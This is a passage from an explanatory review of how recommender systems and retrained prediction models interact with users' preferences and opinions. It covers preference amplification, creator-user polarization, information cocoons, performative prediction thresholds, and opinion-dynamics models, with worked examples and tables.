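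The objection rules out infinite interest, but a recommender can still leave a user's preferences stuck somewhere they wouldn't otherwise have gone. In their simulations of mere exposure, a recommender that always showed the item with the highest predicted rating kept repeating one item and drew the user all the way to it. Adding a baseline pull of 0.01, a strength they used elsewhere, would still leave the user 91% of the way there.

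Their third effect, operant conditioning, does produce boredom. The user moves towards content that beats expectations and away from content that disappoints, and expectations follow past ratings with a delay. Under the same recommender, enthusiasm for an item climbs until expectations catch up. A small disappointment then reduces the user's interest, which pushes the next rating further below the average of past ratings, and interest falls to nearly zero before it rises in another item. The user's interests keep cycling this way and neither settle nor grow without limit. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, and they didn't test any of their models against data from a platform.

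### Amplification that slows down but never reverses

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, made a different criticism of the DeepMind model, which is that it treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a user's reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. Their own model uses matrix factorization, a standard technique that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get a score s, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert s into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. The system favours items with high scores and adjusts the user's list after each response.

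The user likes items with positive scores a little more often than the system predicts, and items with negative scores a little less often. A sensitivity γ between 0 and 1 sets the size of this gap. With γ = 0.5, the system predicts a 67% chance that the user likes an item with a score of 0.71, while the true chance is 84%. At a score of 2, the predicted chance is 88.1% and the true chance is 88.6%, because a user with a firm opinion has little room left to change.

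The system then corrects its prediction upwards, the user exceeds the new prediction too, and so on. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the user's list, treated as a vector, gets longer at every step, as long as the items vary in every feature and the user doesn't start out exactly indifferent. Complete indifference is the only resting point, and it is unstable. This growth happens for any positive γ, so sensitivity has no threshold and affects only the speed.

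A score can grow at every step, but by negligible amounts. For a single item with a list of length 1, a learning rate of 1 and γ = 0.5, moving the score from 2 to 3 takes roughly 8,000 updates, and moving it from 3 to 4 takes more than ten million. Growth continues for longer in a large catalogue because some items always have moderate scores. In the simulations, which ran for 200 to 750 steps, predicted probabilities moved towards 0 and 1.

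The single-item example has no threshold because nothing damps the score. Many recommenders, including the one simulated by Curmei and colleagues, have a penalty that shrinks large values. If each update in the example also shrank the score by 10%, the runaway would become a pitchfork bifurcation, with indifference stable for any γ below about 0.086. At γ = 0.5, the score would settle near 1.05, where the predicted probability is 74%.

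Another weakness is that the user's true preferences depend directly on the system's estimate of them, which the user never sees. Curmei and colleagues doubt that this gets the causes right. The model is therefore better evidence about how predictions can follow changing preferences than about what changes those preferences.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook, with about 37,000 users in each of two groups. More than 25% of the videos these users had been getting contained borderline nudity. For three weeks, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for one group. That group saw less of the content, and its members' likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. So a feed can apparently show users more of something than they want. But the experiment didn't measure whether earlier exposure had increased their interest, which the theory depends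 on.

### When creators adapt too

Content creators also respond to the recommender, by making more of what their audience likes. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) modelled both users and creators in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*. Each user and creator is an arrow of fixed length, and only its direction can change. Nobody's interest can therefore grow without limit, but nobody gets bored either. Users turn towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Creators turn towards users who like their work and away from those who don't.

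Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator always has at least a small, fixed chance of reaching every user, everyone ends up pointing in nearly the same direction or in two opposite ones. They call both outcomes polarization, although the first is homogenization. The proof assumes that creators adapt slowly enough compared with users, but polarization also appeared in simulations that broke this condition.

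Once users reach the two-camp state, they never leave it. Content from a user's own camp keeps them close to it, and content from the opposite camp pushes them back towards their own. From almost any starting position, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to this state. Since every recommendation has a positive chance, so does the whole sequence, and over unlimited time it will happen.

This guarantee puts no useful limit on how long polarization could take. With 100 users, 50 creators and the paper's standard settings, the guaranteed minimum chance of any particular step in the sequence is about 1 in 10^257. But the simulations at those settings polarized within 1,000 steps.

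The proof also shows why some popular remedies backfire. Adding a little random traffic to every feed to increase variety gives every creator a chance of reaching every user, which is the condition that guarantees collapse. Creators with overlapping audiences then move in the same direction. Rewarding varied recommendations doesn't remove the condition, and in simulations based on film ratings, a stronger reward increased the tendency to polarize.

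Restricting each user to the few most relevant creators did help. The table shows the results after 1,000 steps with 50 creators. The tendency to polarize is the average similarity between creators, counting opposites as similar, so 1 means complete collapse. Creator diversity is the average distance between creators.

| Creators available to each user | Tendency to polarize | Creator diversity | Variety in one user's recommendations |
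|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (all) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.31 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.40 | 0.00 |

The first row shows that average distance can be misleading, since two equal and opposite camps score 1.00. The last row is about what creators pointing in random directions would score, so the restriction seems mainly to preserve the initial variety, and it does this by showing each user items that are almost identical to one another. That is an improvement if one worries more about two large camps than about many small bubbles.

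The type of restriction also matters. Hiding only content a user would dislike led to nearly complete collapse, usually into a single camp, while a much stricter relevance requirement worked about as well as a short list of creators.

Lin and colleagues also tried holding some of each user's features constant, as age would be. The more features they fixed, the less the system polarized. They suggest that fixed features may be one reason real platforms are less polarized than the theorem implies. Fixed features act much like the prejudice in the single-reader model.

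### Information cocoons

A user's feed can narrow even if their interests never change. Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, simulated people who accepted every film recommendation and gave exactly the rating the system predicted. After ten rounds of retraining, the average distance between recommended films had fallen from 6.75 to 6.30. The simulation had no separate process that changed people's tastes, so a narrower feed alone isn't evidence of the runaway interests that Jiang and colleagues describe.

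In the largest study of narrowing, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, Jinghua Piao, Jiazhen Liu and colleagues define an information cocoon by a loss of information entropy, a measure of how widely and evenly a user's content is spread over topics. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*, entropy fell for more than 57% of active users over a year on video and news services. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how far entropy fell, since ordinary fluctuation alone could lower it for about half of all users.

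Their model of the loop predicts critical transitions between three states: diverse content, a partial cocoon and a deep cocoon. Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* describes two forces that push a user towards the deep cocoon: matching by similarity, where the algorithm offers more of what the user has already seen, and positive feedback, which amplifies that matching. Negative feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and random exploration push the other way. A bored user can therefore escape in this model, provided the algorithm receives some signal of the boredom. The 57% figure is consistent with a threshold but doesn't demonstrate one, because gradual narrowing would also lower entropy.

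A later study of news recommenders, *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025), found that the spread of topics shrank from round to round and leveled off in the last rounds. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) used language models as simulated users and found that feeds narrowed under every recommender tested. They generally narrowed less under generative recommenders, which build up an item's code from broad category to fine detail, than under systems that match users directly to individual items.

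It is less clear whether one person can escape narrow recommendations. Noordeh and colleagues had a single simulated user manipulate their own ratings, for instance by giving high marks to random films or to films unlike any they had watched. None of the strategies significantly widened the recommendations, which also depended on other users' ratings.

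## When does a system retrained on its own effects settle down?

Platforms regularly retrain their recommenders on fresh data, but the previous version has already influenced that data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a general theory of this loop in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

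The theory requires only limits on how much the data change when the model changes and on how much the next model changes in response to the data. It makes no assumptions about how people form opinions.

### The gain of one round of retraining

Let θ be a model's parameters, the list of numbers that determines its predictions. Retraining looks for the θ with the lowest average loss, a measure of prediction error, on the data that appeared under the current model. A model is stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Whether retraining gets there depends on three numbers:

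- The sensitivity s (the paper writes ε) limits the response of the data. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most s. The difference is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one set into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit.
- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. A high γ means a steep-sided bowl with a clear lowest point.

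If the current model is one unit away from a stable one, its data differ from the stable model's data by at most s. This difference changes the slope of the loss by at most sβ. Since the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its lowest point shifts by at most sβ/γ, so the next model is at most that far from the stable one.

If sβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. Each round of retraining reduces the distance to that model to at most sβ/γ times what it was before.

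This result is the closest match in this literature to the idea of loop gain. The factor limits how much of a disturbance can remain after one pass around the loop, and it separates the people's contribution, s, from the learning system's contribution, β/γ.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition would do. In their example, the outcome is always 1 + sθ and the model predicts θ, with squared error as the loss. Here β equals γ, and retraining gives

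θ(t+1) = 1 + s·θ(t)

which is the linear loop with gain s and a push of 1, so retraining stops converging once s reaches 1.

For most loops, though, sβ/γ is only an upper limit on the gain, and the true gain can be far lower. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank and 18,357 loan applicants, who adjusted three of their ten recorded features to look less risky. With the bank's loss function, the theorem guarantees convergence only for s below about 0.03. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj adapted this simulation in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2022), and retraining still settled at s = 25. Falling outside the theorem's guarantee is therefore weak evidence that a platform's loop is unstable.

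At very high sensitivity, the bank's models oscillated rather than settling or moving ever further in one direction. Applicants act against the model, so whatever it penalizes becomes less common, and the next model overcorrects. The loop therefore has a negative gain. The theorem covers both positive and negative gain because it limits only the gain's size.

A platform can add damping by penalizing large parameters, which raises γ. In the example above with s = 1.2, retraining runs away, but adding a penalty of 0.5·θ² to the loss lowers the gain to 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, and the model settles at 3.33. The outcome is then 5, so the model is stable but its prediction is permanently too low. A loss with no curvature provides no damping. Perdomo and colleagues give a case with γ = 0 in which the model jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond.

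### A coin that follows its forecast

Another of their examples shows what the loop settles on. Suppose there are two equally large groups of readers, one inclined to like a certain article and one inclined not to. The model predicts that a reader likes it with probability ½ + θ in the first group and ½ − θ in the second. The true probabilities are

½ + μ + sθ and ½ − μ − sθ

where μ is the groups' own inclination and sθ is the performative effect. With μ = 0.2 and no feedback, 70% of the first group like the article, and the correct model is θ = 0.20.

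Now let s be 0.25. Once the platform deploys the model with θ = 0.20, the share of the first group who like the article rises to 75%. Retraining moves θ to 0.25, then to 0.2625, and eventually to μ/(1 − s) = 0.27. This last model is stable because, when it is deployed, the share is 76.7%, as it predicts.

If the platform could compare all models on the data that each produces, it would instead choose θ = μ/(1 − 2s) = 0.40, which has the lowest error. The table gives the figures for the first group, and the second group's figures mirror them.

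| Model | θ | Predicted share | Actual share | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model without feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| The same model once feedback begins | 0.20 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable model | 0.27 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Best model | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The best model by the platform's loss is wrong by ten percentage points. It still has the lowest error because it pushes the two groups further apart, which makes each reader easier to predict. A reader might reasonably prefer the model that moves them least.

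### Settling on the worst model

Stable models get most of the attention partly because they are easier to find and to check. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that one can confirm a model is stable by retraining it once on its own data. Confirming that it is the best model requires knowing how people would respond to every other model.

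Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models are close together if the feedback is weak and the loss doesn't change too quickly with the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give a case where this guarantee is empty. One can read it as a story about a feed. Let θ be the slant of the feed and z the reader's taste, which follows the feed, so that z = sθ. The platform's loss is

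−β·θ·z + (γ/2)·θ²

The system's loss falls when slant and taste agree and rises when the slant is extreme. Each round of retraining takes the reader's current taste as given and multiplies the slant by sβ/γ. With β = γ = 1 and s = 0.75, the slant shrinks by a quarter each round and settles at zero.

A deployed slant of θ, however, has a loss of (γ/2 − sβ)·θ², because taste follows it. With these numbers, the loss is −0.25·θ², so if slants can range from −1 to 1, it is 0 at the neutral feed and −0.25 at either extreme. Retraining has therefore settled on the worst available model by the platform's own measure. Because retraining doesn't account for the model's effect on taste, a small slant never appears to reduce the loss. The neutral feed may well be better for the reader, though.

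So there is a second threshold at sβ/γ = ½. Below it, and under a technical condition on how the data respond, the loss of deployed models is bowl-shaped, so a platform can find the best model by gradual search. Above it, the bowl can turn upside down, as in this example, but it doesn't have to. Miller and colleagues describe an election forecast that shifts the final margin in proportion to the model's parameters. With squared error, the loss stays bowl-shaped however strong the effect is.

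They use "echo chamber" as an analogy for a stable model, which fits the data it has shaped but may not fit other data well. The term doesn't refer to groups of people in their paper.

### Memory and partial response

The basic theory assumes that people respond to each new model as if it were the first. Tastes presumably carry over from one version of a recommender to the next, so Brown and colleagues let the new data depend on both the new model and the previous data. If s limits both influences, the condition for guaranteed convergence tightens from sβ/γ < 1 to

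s·(1 + β/γ) < 1

In the example, the outcome becomes 1 + s·(previous outcome) + s·θ. Retraining sets the prediction θ to the previous outcome, so the loop gain is 2s, and the limit on s for the system to settle falls from 1 to ½.

Memory brings the threshold closer in the example because the previous outcome adds an influence on top of the model's, but it doesn't always do so. Brown and colleagues also describe populations in which a fraction δ of the data catches up with the current model each round while the rest stays as it was. If the part that catches up has the outcome 1 + sθ, the loop gain is 1 − δ(1 − s), which is below 1 whenever s is below 1, whatever the value of δ. With s = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the gain is 0.95 instead of 0.5, and a disturbance takes 13.5 rounds to halve instead of one, but the resting point is the same. The stricter condition fails here even though the loop settles.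 Brown and colleagues also prove that the original threshold still guarantees convergence when groups each respond to the model from a fixed number of rounds ago.

Inertia slows the loop, while memory that reinforces the model's effect can make the loop unstable. A platform that watches a slow loop for a few weeks could easily mistake it for one that has settled.

Some people don't respond to a model at all. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let a share r of the data come from sources that the model doesn't influence. The factor then becomes

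(1 − r)·sβ/γ

When sβ/γ is 1.5, retraining is guaranteed to settle if more than a third of the data is unresponsive. For example, if 40% is unresponsive (r = 0.4), the factor is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, which is below 1.

Data that don't respond to the model prevent a runaway, but they can still change for other reasons, such as the news or the season, and then the stable model moves too. If it moves one unit per round in a constant direction and the loop has a gain of 0.9, the platform's model ends up ten units behind it.

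### Does the threshold survive?

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a weaker kind of stability requires no limit on how people respond. Their result applies to no-regret algorithms, whose average loss ends up no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever the data are. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, has this property when the loss is convex. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest batch, also has it when the loss is strongly convex.

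The platform keeps every model that the algorithm has produced and picks one at random for each prediction. This mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would do better, on average, on the data that the mixture produces, except by a margin that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

For a single fixed model, the old threshold still applies. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding a stable model when sβ/γ exceeds 1 is PPAD-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. If the response has jumps, there may be no stable model. Jumps are common where decisions have a cutoff, for instance when schools give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. A recommender that always shows the top-scoring item also produces jumps, since a tiny change in scores can change which item it shows.

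Their simplest example has such a jump, with an outcome of 0 if the prediction is above ½ and 1 otherwise. A model retrained only on the latest data alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. A model trained on all past data predicts the average of past outcomes, which starts 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and approaches ½. The outcomes keep switching between 1 and 0 even as these predictions settle, because every other prediction is slightly above ½.

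Keeping old data doesn't stop a runaway either. In the linear example with s = 1.5, suppose the model starts at θ = 0 and the platform allows only values up to 10. Retraining on the latest data reaches 10 in round 6, while retraining on all past data reaches it in round 29. In both cases the model then stays at 10 while the outcome stays at 16. No permitted model fits better, so the loop counts as stable, and from the platform's point of view the threshold has disappeared. But the model still pushes people's behaviour to the edge of the range, and keeping all past data only delays this by 23 rounds.

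### Same readers, different hits

A retraining loop can be unpredictable even when users' tastes don't change. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (Burghardt and Lerman, 2021) simulates 4,000 users who each receive one new item per round from a catalogue of 200. Each user has a fixed probability of choosing each item. The system starts with data on 0.1% of all user-item pairs, predicts the rest by matrix factorization, and retrains after every round.

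Burghardt and Lerman use "instability" to mean that an item's popularity varies widely from one run of the simulation to another. A system that always recommended the item with the highest predicted probability was unstable in this sense after 100 rounds. Popularity was also a poor guide to how much users would have liked the items. Both problems got worse when users more often chose items for reasons unrelated to the items' features.

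The cause is easy to see in the simplest version of the predictor, which has a single number for each user and each item. It ranks the items identically for everyone, so everyone gets the same recommendation, chosen on the basis of the small initial sample. The system then collects plenty of data on the items it ranked highest early on and little on anything else, so it is slow to detect its mistakes.

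Mixing in some random recommendations made popularity more consistent between runs and closer to true appeal. Users also chose more items overall, because the better data improved the other recommendations. In the single-reader model, by contrast, exploration reduced the platform's clicks.

The differences between runs are temporary in this simulation because every user has seen every item by round 200. A real catalogue is far too large for that, so differences caused by early chance events could last much longer.

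### When people also influence each other

Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, combine retraining with the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each person has an innate opinion between 0 and 1 that never changes. A round begins when the platform shows people content based on its predictions of their opinions, which moves each person to

starting opinion = (1 − b)·innate opinion + b·prediction

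where b is the person's susceptibility to the platform. People then talk to their contacts for K steps. At each step, a person's opinion becomes

new opinion = (1 − a)·starting opinion + a·average opinion of contacts

where a is their susceptibility to peers. Finally, the platform observes the resulting opinions and retrains. In the main version it predicts perfectly, so each person's next prediction is simply the opinion they have just expressed.

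Such a platform can affect opinions even though it only tells people what they already think. Those opinions have already moved closer together through conversation, and the platform uses them to set the next starting point, so the same averaging happens again.

Let λ be the fraction of a disagreement that survives one round of conversation. In the long run, the disagreement D that remains from an innate disagreement D₀ satisfies D = λ·[(1 − b)·D₀ + b·D], which gives

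D = D₀·λ(1 − b)/(1 − bλ)

The loop gain is bλ for disagreement and b for a shift that everyone shares. For example, λ is ⅓ for two people with innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 who are each other's only contact, if a = 0.5 and they talk until their opinions stop changing.

| Susceptibility to the platform, b | Final opinions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 and 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.407 and 0.593 | 0.186 |
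| 0.5 | 0.440 and 0.560 | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | 0.486 and 0.514 | 0.029 |
| 0.99 | 0.499 and 0.501 | 0.003 |

Here, opinions homogenize by gradual drift. Wu and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same susceptibilities and the same number of contacts, raising b smoothly reduces the variance of opinions without changing their average. People agree fully only in the limit b = 1, where innate opinions no longer have any influence. Because every step takes an average, the gain can't exceed 1 and the loop can't run away. Retraining converges more slowly when people are more susceptible, and the susceptibility of the most susceptible person limits how slow it can get.

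The platform alone doesn't make people's opinions more alike. If people ignore their peers, then a = 0 and λ = 1, and the gap stays at its innate size for any b below 1. The result also depends on the platform reflecting opinions back accurately. The recommender in the single-reader model instead chose between two extremes and usually made readers more extreme.

A platform that can't observe everyone creates further connections between people. Suppose it predicts that everyone it lacks data on holds the average observed opinion. Someone who never listens to their contacts can then still move towards other people's opinions, because those opinions determine the prediction they receive.

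The platform's influence can also reach people who don't respond to it. For example, suppose three people all know each other and have innate opinions of 0, with a = 0.5. The platform always predicts 1 for the first person, who adopts that as their starting opinion. The second ignores the platform. If the third ignores it too, the second person's opinion rises to 0.20 through conversation alone. If the third is fully susceptible and gets accurate predictions, the second person's opinion rises to 0.30, because retraining preserves and builds on the third person's shift. Wu and colleagues prove that this amplification grows with the susceptibility of the people in between, in groups of any size where everyone knows each other.

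They tested these results in simulations with 2,163 connected users of the social network Pokec, using what users had written about smoking in their profiles as their innate opinions. The platform observed 80% of the users and retrained 30 times. They tried four prediction methods: perfect prediction, the average opinion, a linear regression and a small neural network. The variance of opinions shrank towards zero under all four. When they steered a random 10% of users towards 1, the opinion of a user who ignored the platform moved further with each round of retraining.

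The network and the initial opinions are real, but the response to the platform is a strong assumption. Susceptibility to the platform averaged about 0.9, so predictions supplied roughly nine tenths of each starting opinion. In the two-person example, a susceptibility of 0.1 narrows the gap by only 7%.

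## At what point do people who influence each other stop agreeing?

When people average their opinions, contact can only bring them closer together, which is why the platform modelled by Wu and colleagues made opinions more alike. In the model from *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks* (Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2019), a contact who leans to one side instead moves a person's opinion in that direction, even if the person is already more extreme than the contact.

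### A push in place of an average

Each person's opinion x is a number without limits. Zero is neutral, the sign gives the side and the size gives the conviction. Opinions change continuously:

rate of change of x = −x + K · (sum of tanh(α·y) over current contacts)

where y is a contact's opinion. The first term is damping. Someone without any contacts drifts back to neutral, losing 63% of their conviction per unit of time. K is the strength of social influence, and because tanh levels off, no single contact can push harder than K.

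Baumann and colleagues call α the controversialness of the topic. It determines how strongly a contact with a mild opinion influences someone. A contact with an opinion of 0.2 exerts 1% of the maximum influence at α = 0.05 and 54% at α = 3.

Contacts change from moment to moment. Each person has an activity, the chance that they become active in a given time step. An active person picks m others and influences them, and each of those others influences the active person in return with probability r, the reciprocity. In the simulations, most of the 1,000 people were rarely active and a few were active almost all the time.

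The threshold follows from looking at small opinions, for which tanh(αy) is nearly αy. Let A be the mean activity. In an average time step, a person receives m·A pushes from people who contact them and another r·m·A pushes in reply to contacts of their own. If everybody shares the same small opinion x, then

rate of change of x = [(1 + r)·K·m·A·α − 1]·x

The opinion fades if the bracket is negative and grows if it is positive. The critical controversialness is therefore

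1 / [(1 + r)·K·m·A]

The ratio of the group's push to the pull towards neutral is (1 + r)·K·m·A·α, which corresponds to loop gain. With the paper's values of K = 3, m = 10 and r = 0.5, and a mean activity of about 0.041, the threshold is α = 0.54. At α = 0.05 the ratio is 0.09, and the simulated opinions all converged to neutral. At α = 3 it is 5.5, and opinions moved far outside their starting range of −1 to 1.

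The change at the threshold is continuous but steep. In the averaged equation, the typical opinion settles at 0 for any α up to 0.54, at 0.33 for α = 0.55, at 0.94 for α = 0.6 and at 1.84 for α = 3.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally active, but the most active people send more pushes and get more replies, so they sustain one another's opinions. Accounting for the full spread of activity levels lowers the threshold to about 0.36. The spread also makes some people much more extreme than others. At α = 3, with everybody on the same side, the least active people settle near 1.4 and the most active near 16.

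The number of people each person can reach also matters. *Opinion Dynamics on Complex Networks* (Dong, Zhang and Kong, 2023) adapted the model so that people influence only their neighbours in a fixed social network. In this version, the threshold falls as the network gets denser. In a sparse network, people returned to neutral even at α = 3, because too few contacts reinforced their views.

### One side or two camps

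Crossing the threshold makes people extreme, but they may all be extreme in the same direction. Whether they disagree depends on homophily, the tendency to interact with people like oneself. In the model, the chance that an active person picks a given person is proportional to the distance between their opinions raised to the power −β. At β = 0, everyone is equally likely to be picked. At β = 3, someone at a distance of 0.1 is a thousand times as likely to be picked as someone at a distance of 1. Baumann and colleagues note that β may reflect platform algorithms as well as people's own choices.

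With α = 3 and β = 0, the whole population ended up on one side, and which side was random. With β = 3, it split into two camps, even when only about 5% of people began on the minus side. Dong and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and in their version the starting opinions do affect the outcome.

The split is only metastable, meaning it lasts a long time but one side eventually absorbs the other. In simulations with 250 people, the average lifetime grew at least exponentially with β, until it was too long to simulate. These results don't provide a formula for a critical level of homophily. But if lifetimes grow exponentially, a modest increase in β could turn a brief split into one that outlasts the issue.

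A simplified calculation shows roughly how much separation a lasting split requires. Suppose two equal camps have mirror-image opinions, everyone is equally active, and a constant share of the influence on each person comes from the other camp. With the paper's other values, the split is stable if that share is below about 35% at α = 3, or below about 17% at α = 1. People can therefore stay divided on a very controversial topic despite a lot of contact with the other side.

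### Attention, resistance and the network

Bizyaeva and colleagues, whose model also has a threshold at which a neutral group forms opinions, work out how that threshold depends on who listens to whom. For two options, their equation is

rate of change of x = −d·x + u·S(α·x + γ·(sum of contacts' opinions)) + b

Here d is resistance, u is attention, S is a saturating function and b is an outside input such as news. The letter α now stands for how strongly a person's own opinion reinforces itself, and γ is the weight of a contact's opinion. Without inputs, opinions form when attention exceeds

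d / (α + γλ)

λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who listens to whom. If everybody has the same number of contacts, λ equals that number. For ten people with d, α and γ all equal to 1, the threshold is 0.33 if they sit in a ring and listen only to their two neighbours (λ = 2), and 0.10 if everybody listens to everybody else (λ = 9).

Baumann and colleagues' model has the same structure. Its resistance is 1, K acts as attention, and the expected number of pushes, (1 + r)·m·A, replaces the network term.

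With a positive γ, people lean towards their contacts' opinions, and a group just past the threshold always ends up on one side. With a negative γ, people lean away from them, and the group typically splits. The threshold then depends on the most negative eigenvalue λ, which is −2 for the ring of ten and −1 if everyone listens to everyone. With γ = −1, the threshold is 0.33 for the ring and 0.50 if everyone listens to everyone. Denser contact thus makes it easier for a group to end up on one side but harder for it to split.

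Near the threshold, a group is extremely sensitive to small inputs because the gain of the saturating loop is close to 1. The resistance pulls opinions back almost exactly as hard as the group pushes them on, so hardly anything opposes the input. At the threshold, only saturation limits the response. The response is then proportional to the cube root of the input, so an input a thousand times weaker still has a tenth of the effect.

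Near the threshold for agreement, which side the group takes depends on a weighted sum of everyone's inputs, in which central people's inputs have larger weights. In a star-shaped network with one person in the middle and nine around them, an input to the central person counts three times as much as the same input to anyone else. Evidence that reaches one well-connected person can therefore outweigh equally strong opposing evidence that reaches two others.

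### When strong opinions attract attention

So far attention has been constant, but people may follow a topic more closely once they or their friends feel strongly about it. Bizyaeva and colleagues add this as a second feedback loop, in which a person's attention rises along an S-shaped curve as their own and their friends' opinions get stronger.

The result is a threshold in the input, above which a person forms a strong opinion. In one example, a neutral person who receives an input of 0.5 forms only a weak opinion. An input of 1 produces a strong one, because the initial response raises attention, which amplifies the response further. If the input then switches to −1, the person changes sides if the maximum attention is 1, but keeps their old opinion if it is 2.5.

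In a group, a strong opinion can spread. Bizyaeva and colleagues simulated five people with inputs of size 0.05, one of them negative and four positive. Everybody's opinion stayed weak until the input to one of the four rose to 0.25. What happened next depended on γ:

- With γ = 1, all five people adopted strong positive opinions, including the one whose own input was negative.
- With γ = −1, the same event split the group.
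- With γ = 0, opinions had no direct influence on one another but attention still spread, and everybody became strongly committed to the side of their own small input.

In the last case, people end up firmly divided even though nobody has persuaded anyone. A recommender system that only made people pay more attention to an issue could have this effect if they already leaned in different directions.

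In *Analysis and control of agreement and disagreement opinion cascades*, Franci, Bizyaeva and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting change of opinion as switch-like. However, someone who forms an opinion early can still change it if others send strong enough signals.

The strength of this second loop also affects the type of threshold. Cathcart, Belaustegui and colleagues (2024), in *Spiking Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics (S-NOD) for Agile Decision-Making*, analyse a single decision-maker whose attention is u₀ + c·x², where x is the opinion, u₀ is basic attention and c sets how fast attention rises as the opinion strengthens. The neutral state becomes unstable when u₀ exceeds d/a, where d is the strength of the pull back to neutral and a is the strength of self-reinforcement. With d = 1 and a = 2, this threshold is 0.5 for every value of c. If c is below d³/(3a), or about 0.17, opinions grow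 gradually from neutral as u₀ rises past 0.5. If c is above that value, strong opinions are already stable before u₀ reaches 0.5, which makes the shift sudden and hard to undo.

They then add a slow counterforce that lowers attention after a strong opinion has lasted for a while. Opinions now rise and fall in bursts, and the decision-maker can respond quickly when the evidence changes. The model is meant to help a robot avoid an oncoming person. Much of the work on attention feedback has a similar engineering aim and uses illustrative parameter values. It is evidence of what such feedback could do in a group of people, but it doesn't show how strong the feedback is on a social network.

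### Uneven weighing of evidence

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, ask whether homophily, the preference for contacts like oneself, can divide people by itself. They call a process polarizing if it increases disagreement between connected people, measured as the sum of squared differences in opinion across all links, weighted by link strength. They prove that the repeated averaging in the DeGroot model never increases this sum, however strong the homophily.

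They then add biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence for one's own view readily and scrutinize evidence against it. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), people with opposing views became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence. In the model, an opinion x between 0 and 1 measures a person's support for position 1 over position 0. The person multiplies the support they hear for position 1 by x^b and the support for position 0 by (1 − x)^b, where b is the strength of the bias. If b is 0, the person averages without bias. If b is 1, someone at 0.8 gives evidence for their own side four times as much weight as evidence for the other.

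Bias can move people who see identical information to opposite positions. Suppose 60% of the evidence supports position 1 and everyone has a bias of 2. The formula then gives a tipping point at 0.4. Someone who starts at 0.45 moves to 1, while someone who starts at 0.35 moves to 0.

For people who influence one another, Dandekar and colleagues analyse two equal groups that start at mirror-image opinions, such as 0.6 and 0.4. The homophily h is how many times more likely a link is within a group than between groups. In the simplest case, where people give no separate weight to their own previous opinion, each round changes the odds x/(1 − x) to

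new odds = (old odds)^b × (support heard for 1) / (support heard for 0)

When both groups are close to neutral, this multiplies the logarithm of the odds by

b + (h − 1)/(h + 1)

which is the loop gain for disagreement. The part due to homophily is 0.6 for h = 4 and 0.98 for h = 99, and it can never reach 1. Homophily on its own therefore only delays agreement. Bias adds to the gain, which passes 1 when b exceeds 2/(h + 1). This is the boundary in Dandekar and colleagues' theorem between consensus and lasting disagreement. For h = 4 it is at b = 0.4.

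| Bias b (with h = 4) | Where the two groups settle |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.41 | 0.64 and 0.36 |
| 0.45 | 0.79 and 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 and 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 and 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.999 and 0.001 |
| 1 or more | 1 and 0 |

Dandekar and colleagues emphasize a different boundary, at b = 1. When b is at least 1, the two groups move to opposite extremes from any starting distance, whenever homophily is above 1. But the table shows little change at b = 1 when h is 4, because the groups are almost completely divided well before then. They stop agreeing at b = 0.4, and more homophily lowers that threshold.

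Between the two boundaries, whether the process polarizes depends on where the groups start. With b = 0.5, groups that start at 0.6 and 0.4 move apart to 0.87 and 0.13, while groups that start at 0.95 and 0.05 move closer together, to the same two values.

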